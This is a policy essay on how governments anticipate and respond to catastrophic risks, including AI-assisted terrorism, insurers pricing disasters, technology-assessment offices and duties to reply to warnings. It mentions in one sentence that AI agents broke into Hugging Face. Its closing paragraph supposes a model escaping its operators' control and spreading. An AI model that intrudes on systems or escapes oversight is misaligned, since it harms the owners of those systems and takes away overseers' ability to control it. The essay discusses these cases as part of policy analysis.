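In a pre-mortem, planners assume that a plan has failed and work backwards to find out why. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center applied this method to AI-assisted terrorism in 2026. They counted an attack as major if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds borrowed from laws on frontier AI. Their aims included preventing such an attack and having an informed analysis ready if one happened, so that governments could prevent the next one.

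Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that they expect a major attack to involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, or a closed model that its developer has protected poorly. Developers of closed models can combine several safeguards, such as removing dangerous research from the training data, filtering requests and watching for suspicious users. Most of these safeguards stop working once a model is on somebody else's computer.

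This is useful because it directs attention to particular weaknesses, whatever the exact chance of an attack. Only some of it can be tested as a forecast. Casper said that "something's eventually going to happen", which no year without an incident could disprove. But he also said that open models stay about six months behind closed ones, and a forecasting tournament could score his prediction that an open model might match the cyber skills of the leading mid-2026 models by around Christmas.

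A pre-mortem may also make its chosen disaster seem more typical than it is. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It predicts that terrorists will mostly use widely available tools opportunistically, and that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important uses. If so, a government that prepared only for one spectacular attack would be unprepared for most terrorist uses of AI.

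### Asking insurers to price a disaster

The US government already makes insurance companies estimate the cost of attacks that have never happened, as *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created a programme to share the largest terrorism losses between the government and private insurers. The Treasury has collected data for the programme every year since 2016, and all but small insurers have had to supply it since 2017.

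Officials write a detailed scenario for this exercise. In the one for 2026, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury specifies where the plane hits, what kinds of buildings it damages, and how long the cloud service might be down. Each insurer calculates what it would have to pay under its own policies, and a third party combines the results. For one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses came to more than $240 billion. The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

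Carpenter and colleagues want the government to do the same for AI disasters. They argue that insurers have skills and data that the organisers of war games lack, and that careful pricing would calm exaggerated fears and expose neglected dangers. The earlier theoretical paper, *Dark Speculation*, proposes separating the people who write the scenarios from those who price them, so that an author's enthusiasm for a scenario doesn't affect its estimated likelihood.

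However, the terrorism exercise mainly produces the size of a loss, and a decision about prevention also needs its frequency. In the simplest model used in *Dark Speculation*, disasters arrive at random at a steady rate, and the expected annual loss is

*disasters per year × average loss per disaster*.

A $240 billion disaster has an expected cost of $240 million a year if its annual probability is 1 in 1,000, but $24 million if it is 1 in 10,000. The paper proposes that insurers estimate the probability too, but they would be guessing like everyone else, because the events are unprecedented. A decade without a disaster could not show whose guesses were good.

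EconoFact reports that insurers often lack confidence that they can cover large AI losses, partly because they have no reliable data on such losses. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, which cites the *Financial Times*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes made by chatbots and AI agents.

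This does not defeat the proposal, because insurers can estimate a loss without offering to cover it. They already know a good deal about power cuts, lost business and damaged buildings, whatever causes them. They could contribute much less on a loss of human control over AI, and nothing useful on extinction, after which there would be no claims to pay.

### Choosing a method for a decision

Forecasting tournaments suit decisions that depend on events in the next year or two, especially if officials face similar questions repeatedly. A health agency could use one to judge whether a bird flu virus will start to spread between people by spring, and an AI safety institute could use one to estimate when open models will acquire a particular skill. Because the outcomes would soon be known, forecasters could check their accuracy and officials could learn whom to trust.

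When setting a budget, officials should first check whether forecasters' disagreement about a disaster's probability would change the decision. Suppose the disaster would cost $500 billion and a programme would halve the loss. A forecaster who puts the probability at 3% a year should be willing to pay up to $7.5 billion a year for the programme, and one who puts it at 0.1% should be willing to pay up to $250 million. Both should support a programme that costs $100 million a year, so officials can fund it without knowing which forecast is right. The forecasters would disagree about one that costs $1 billion a year, and the case for it would be stronger if it also helped with familiar emergencies.

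Capability-based planning is better for deciding who takes charge in an AI emergency and what legal powers they need. These arrangements are usually cheap but hard to improvise. A survey like the one by Saeri and colleagues can help planners choose which kinds of crisis to include. A pre-mortem suits a company or regulator that controls the safeguards on a particular system. Insurers' estimates would help a finance ministry that might have to pay for the damage.

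These methods don't help much with a single irreversible decision, such as whether to allow an experiment that might release a mirror bacterium. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* says that policymakers have often seen the forces behind major events but failed to plan for the most difficult forms those events could take. Assuming the worst is sensible when caution means giving up little, as with mirror bacteria, which no company needs. The swine flu vaccinations of 1976 showed that it is much harder to justify for every imaginable disaster.

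## Which institutions make governments act on warnings?

Good planning methods achieve little if ministers shelve the results, as the British government largely did after the Cygnus exercise. Reformers have proposed several kinds of permanent body to prevent this, and some have existed long enough to be assessed. They differ in whether they see further ahead than ministries do, whether anyone must respond to them, whether they control money, and whether they survive a change of government.

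Ministries need help anticipating risks. University of Cambridge researchers argue that public administrations tend to be slow to take up new issues, manage risk badly, lack technical experts or fail to imagine what could happen. But a body that corrects all of these faults can still lack the power to make governments act.

### Congress's own technology office

In the 1960s, members of Congress had to judge expensive technical projects largely on the word of the agencies that wanted them. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees took expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it early notice of the good and bad effects new technologies might have. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* traces the office's history.

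A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the Office of Technology Assessment. According to the office's *The OTA Legacy*, most studies began with a request from a committee's chair and its senior minority member. Staff checked whether they had the resources and whether interest was broad and bipartisan, and the board decided whether to proceed. Each major study had a panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times to criticise the work. The office did not ask the panel to reach a consensus, and it took responsibility for the conclusions. The board authorised the release of each report. The reports set out options without telling Congress which to choose.

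This usually took one to two years. The office had about 200 staff and a budget of $21.3 million in 1995, roughly a twentieth of what Congress's auditor, the GAO, had. Over its lifetime it produced 755 reports, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). It finished a record 61 in its last year, at about $350,000 each. To finish them before the office closed, however, staff worked long hours and shortened some of the reports.

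In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an aircraft releasing 100 kilograms of anthrax spores upwind of Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, depending on the weather. Congress did not restrict who could possess such agents until after the anthrax letters of 2001.

A study of lie detectors had a more visible effect. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to test many more federal employees, and a House committee asked the office whether the machines worked. The office found some evidence that they helped in investigating particular crimes, but very little that they could screen a whole workforce. The White House suspended its plan a few months later. Congress had already paused part of that plan, so the study was one of several pressures. Members of Congress used the study again before passing a 1988 law that banned most private employers from requiring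 such tests.

Supporters made larger claims. Amo Houghton, a Republican who chaired the board, said that one study of climate change had helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. That shows the study was useful to people drafting and reading bills, but not that it changed the outcome of any vote.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and the next month their senators voted to recommend closing the Office of Technology Assessment. By the office's own account, it had become a symbol of the new leaders' willingness to make cuts, starting with Congress itself. Its defenders included the National Academy of Sciences and Republicans on the office's board, but Senator Edward Kennedy said they fell a few votes short.

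Critics also complained that some of the Office of Technology Assessment's reports arrived after Congress had made the decisions they addressed, and that others seemed to duplicate what the GAO, the Congressional Research Service or the National Academies could do. An article in the office's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* points out that opponents had raised very similar objections before the office existed, which suggests that its record was not the deciding factor in its closure.

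The accusation of political bias did the most lasting damage. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defense secretary, wrote a paper for the office that doubted President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, praised the office's quality controls that year but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the plan. The office's director had chosen three reviewers, who told him not to withdraw the paper, but Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defense. Splitting the office's board evenly between the parties did not convince people who disagreed with such a finding that it was neutral.

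No one was required to respond to the office's reports, and it controlled no money beyond its own budget. It closed after the House changed party control for the first time since the office's creation. Congress never repealed the law that established it. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million to revive it, but the final budget included no money for it.

The GAO has taken over part of the work. It published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, and in 2019 it set up a dedicated team with 49 staff. The team now has more than 100, according to doc.surf's *Office of Technology Assessment*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. A large auditing agency is much harder to abolish than a small office of scientists. But as of 2020 Congress had not made technology assessment one of the GAO's legal duties, and Congress controlled the work through notes attached to spending bills. The GAO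 can also be slow. Its study of virus collecting came out in 2024, after USAID had closed DEEP VZN.

A bigger problem may be that fewer people in Congress have time to read such reports. The National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress asked to review the subject, found that the number of committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. It recommended strengthening the existing agencies and adding a science adviser for Congress, who would also look for emerging issues. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, instead discusses a new Technology Assessment Service. Neither plan would require Congress to respond to a warning.

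### Parliaments that copied the idea

Several European parliaments set up similar offices, and some have outlasted the original. Germany's was set up in 1990 and belongs to the Bundestag, but a research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract. In 2011 the office published a study of a long power cut across several German states. The study concluded that within days the authorities would struggle to supply water, food and medical care, and that the state could fail in its duty to protect life. The Bundestag therefore had an assessment of a catastrophic risk before any such event had happened. German emergency planners still cite the study, although it is hard to show how much they have spent because of it.

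Denmark's Board of Technology became famous for bringing ordinary citizens together to question experts, but the government withdrew its funding at the end of 2011, and the board continues as a private foundation. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology mainly writes briefings of a few pages, which address the complaint that reports are too slow but go into less depth.

Finland has given the task to politicians. Parliament set up the Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession, and made it permanent in 2000. It has 17 members from all the main parties. Once in each four-year term, the government sends parliament a report on long-term issues, and the committee drafts parliament's reply.

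The committee has lasted through governments of left and right, perhaps because it threatens nobody. It rarely handles legislation and has no say over the budget. There is good evidence that it has made foresight a normal part of Finnish politics, but little evidence that it has changed particular laws or spending. Finland's strong emergency preparations are much older than the committee and owe more to the country's border with Russia.

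### Speaking for people who cannot vote

Some countries have appointed an official to represent future generations. The three best-known examples had very different powers.

| Body | In operation | Strongest power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Demanding information and asking for time to comment on a bill, which could delay it | The Knesset chose no successor and repealed the law in 2010 |
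| Hungary's commissioner for future generations | 2008–2011 | Investigating complaints and intervening in court cases | A new government's reforms made the post a deputy to the general ombudsman, with weaker powers |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Since 2016 | Reviewing public bodies and making recommendations they must answer | Still operating |

The Israeli commission had a single commissioner, the former judge Shlomo Shoham. His remit covered a dozen subjects, including health, science and natural resources, but not defence. Some members of the Knesset came to think that an unelected official had too much influence over their timetable, and they also objected to the cost. The commission, which could delay legislation, lasted for one term of office, while the Finnish committee, which has no such power, has lasted for more than thirty years. Three or four cases can't establish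 a rule, but legislators have an obvious reason to keep advisers who can't delay their work.

In Wales, a public body that receives a recommendation from the Future Generations Commissioner must take all reasonable steps to follow it, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to meet the same aim. It must also publish its response. The commissioner cannot veto a decision or fine anyone, and has a budget of about £1.6 million a year.

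The commissioner's supporters often cite the cancellation of a motorway relief road near Newport, which she had argued against. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road in 2019, although a planning inspector had recommended it. It would have cost at least £1.4 billion. Drakeford cited the cost and the environmental damage, so her objection may have helped, but he could well have made the same decision without it.

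In 2019, parents tried to use the law to save a school, but a High Court judge called its main duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and refused to let the case proceed. In 2020, the Auditor General for Wales found that public bodies were applying the law's principles but needed to do so more consistently. The commissioner has worked mostly on transport, housing, health and the environment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found serious faults in Wales's pandemic planning, even though the law had by then been in force for several years.

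### A chief risk officer

A central risk office would deal with catastrophic risks more directly. In its 2021 report on extreme risks, the House of Lords committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a government chief risk officer. Banks have had chief risk officers for years. The departments that take a risk still manage it, but someone with no stake in their plans checks their assumptions and reports to senior leadership.

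British governments normally reply to select committee reports within about two months. Ministers replied to the Lords committee's report in 2022 but did not adopt the office or the chief risk officer. That December they published a resilience framework that included milder versions of both, a head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office and an annual statement to Parliament on risks. The committee therefore secured a reply and some change, but no one independent enough to contradict ministers in public. The Labour government that took office in 2024 has kept and strengthened central leadership.

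Boyd and Wilson compared eight options for where to house a New Zealand body on extreme risks. A team in the prime minister's department would be close to power, but ministers could keep its work secret or use it for political ends. An outside commission could speak freely, but ministers could ignore it. A ministry for the future would have plenty of staff but would answer to one minister and struggle to coordinate the others. The auditor-general is independent and already exists, but auditing past spending requires different skills from imagining new disasters.

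New Zealand has already had trouble with several such institutions. A series of reports on risk by the prime minister's chief science adviser stopped when his term ended and the government changed. An unsupportive government made a legally required public health committee ineffective. Governments also seem to have sometimes ignored the parliamentary commissioner for the environment.

Boyd and Wilson nevertheless recommend a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, working with a select committee. They want a law to guarantee the commissioner's funding and set out what must be reported. Parliament would appoint the commissioner, so a new prime minister could not simply replace them. This is a sensible answer to the New Zealand failures, but it is only a proposal. Parliament could also pass another law to abolish the commissioner, a weakness that Israel's experience exposes.

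### What a scientific panel can change

Governments can also ask scientists to agree on what is known. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. About 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries nominate advisers. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The report summarises research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. By design, it recommends no policies.

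The United Nations has since created its own panel of 40 experts from different regions, over American objections. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its main finding, according to the Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, was that AI is advancing faster than scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. The panel could not rule out catastrophic harm from AI itself or from people misusing it. It also warned that safety tools often depend on limited test data from AI companies, and that many countries cannot assess the systems they rely on.

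A panel like this could matter most to those countries, since a small state without its own testing institute gets an expert summary it could not afford to produce. The summary also makes it harder for governments to excuse inaction by saying they did not know the risks. However, the two panels are less independent than they look, and their agreement partly reflects the views of the same researchers. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and he co-wrote the paper on intelligence explosions by Chan and colleagues.

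Less than two weeks after the UN report, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The official measures that followed, such as the White House Accord, were responses to the break-ins and to the models' hacking skills. It is hard to find one that depended on the panel.

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people. Covid-19 appeared about three months later, which left governments too little time to do much. But they had also neglected many similar earlier warnings.

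Scientific panels have been more effective when a treaty required governments to meet and reconsider their rules. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It also required them to review the limits at least every four years, using assessments by expert panels that had no power over governments. Countries agreed in 1990 to phase the chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline up to 1996.

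This was an unusually favourable case, because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were becoming available. The UN's AI panel does report to a yearly dialogue among governments, but that dialogue has no existing limits to tighten.

### Who decides which catastrophes count?

A panel's conclusions depend partly on who sits on it. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* while working at leading existential risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge. They argue that a narrow group has defined the field. Its most influential definitions come from Nick Bostrom, whose two main papers had 1,046 citations by May 2021. One of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24, though it was much newer. A few very rich donors funded much of the research.

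Cremer and Kemp trace the dominant view to three beliefs. One is that people should explore ways of becoming "posthuman". Another is total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of well-being, so adding more happy people makes the world better. The third is that effects on the very distant future can outweigh the interests of people alive today. Few people seem to hold all three. Under a quarter of philosophers in one survey accepted consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men.

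These beliefs underlie the very broad definition of existential catastrophe that the paper rejects. The definition covers both extinction in a nuclear war and a society that lives fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to find that strange. They also fear that leaders could use such enormous stakes to justify dangerous emergency measures. They propose studying how humanity might die out separately from what kind of future it should want, and letting a much wider public deliberate about that future.

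Popular views can be mistaken, and Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative belief can still be true. Randomly chosen citizens can't work out whether a mirror bacterium would evade the immune system. But they can judge whether a better vaccine is worth a small chance of a pandemic, and a virologist has no special authority on that question. The argument for involving the public is therefore strongest where a decision depends on values, and it doesn't justify settling biological questions by vote.

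### Citizens' assemblies and Taiwan's consultations

A citizens' assembly is meant to provide this wider deliberation. Organisers choose members largely at random, adjust the selection to resemble the population, and give members time to question experts before voting.

Ireland offers the clearest evidence that a citizens' assembly can change policy. The government promised at the start to respond to every recommendation. The assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended much more liberal laws than most politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee took up the proposals, and 66% of voters approved the constitutional change in May 2018. About eighteen months passed between the assembly's first meeting on abortion and the referendum, which would be far too long in an emergency.

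Citizens' assemblies can disappoint, as one in France did. President Macron promised its 150 members that he would pass on their climate proposals "without filter". They produced 149 proposals in 2020, but he rejected some and his government weakened others. In 2021, the members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

Online consultation can be faster. Taiwan used software called Polis in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber. Participants voted on one another's short statements but could not reply to them, which gave them less opportunity to quarrel. The software then picked out statements that opposing groups both supported, and officials used several of these in new rules. On a separate government website, the responsible ministry must respond publicly to any petition that gets 5,000 signatures.

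Plurality recommends "alignment assemblies", in which citizens deliberate about the direction of technology. Taiwan held one in March 2024 on deceptive online advertising, much of it made with AI. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers, and about 450 people joined the discussion. In July the legislature passed a law requiring large platforms to verify their advertisers. The law passed quickly, but scams had already drawn public attention to the subject, and most accounts of the assembly's influence come from Tang and others who ran or supported it.

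None of these cases shows that an assembly can improve preparation for a catastrophe. People already know something about abortion, climate policy and fraud. If the danger were less familiar, whoever chose the experts and wrote the briefing papers would have considerable influence over the result. An assembly could still be useful years before an emergency, for example in deciding how much risk from pathogen research the public will accept.

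### Settling the money and the reply in advance

None of the bodies described so far controls much money. Governments can address this by setting money aside before it is needed. Finland pays for its emergency reserves through a small charge on fuel and electricity, which goes into a fund outside the ordinary state budget, where it is protected from short-term politics. When Covid-19 arrived, the agency that manages the fund could release masks and other equipment from stores it had maintained for decades, while many neighbouring countries had almost nothing in reserve. But secure funding did not guarantee good decisions. The agency then spent about €10 million on new masks that were not good enough for hospitals, and its head resigned.

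Automatic payments need carefully chosen triggers. In 2017 the World Bank opened a pandemic insurance scheme, financed partly by investors who would lose their money if an outbreak met fixed conditions. Ebola killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, but the insurance paid nothing because too few people had died in a second country. It paid about $196 million for Covid-19, after the virus had already spread around the world. The bank closed the scheme in 2021.

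A legal duty to reply to warnings costs much less. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot impose rules. When it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board says recipients have acted on more than 80% of its recommendations. This figure is the board's own and concerns accidents that have already happened, but most advisory bodies have weaker evidence of their influence.

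The duty does not guarantee quick action. From about 1970 the board recommended systems that can stop a train automatically before a collision. Congress required them on many lines in 2008, weeks after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

Britain has applied a similar duty to climate change, a long-term danger. The Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to respond each year to a progress report by an independent committee. The arrangement has survived several changes of government, though the Conservative leader promised in 2025 to repeal the act. Ministers have always replied to the committee, but it has repeatedly found that the country remains poorly prepared for floods and extreme heat.

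Germany shows how little a warning may achieve without such a duty. A 2009 law makes the federal government report to the Bundestag every year on serious dangers to the population. The report published in January 2013 described a hypothetical pandemic, caused by a modified SARS virus, that killed about 7.5 million Germans over three years. This was the right family of viruses, seven years before Covid-19. But the law required the government only to inform parliament, and in early 2020 it had no national stockpile of masks. New Zealand has a similar gap. A 2020 law, which Boyd and Wilson welcome, makes the heads of departments publish long-term briefings independently of ministers, but ministers do not have to say how they will respond.

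A government could adopt the American rule for AI at almost no cost. If an AI safety institute reported that a model could escape its operators' control, the responsible minister would have 90 days to say publicly what the government would do, or why it would do nothing. A legislative committee could review in private any parts of the finding that might have to stay secret. Ninety days would be too long if the model were already spreading, so the institute would also need a faster way to reach whoever can order a shutdown.
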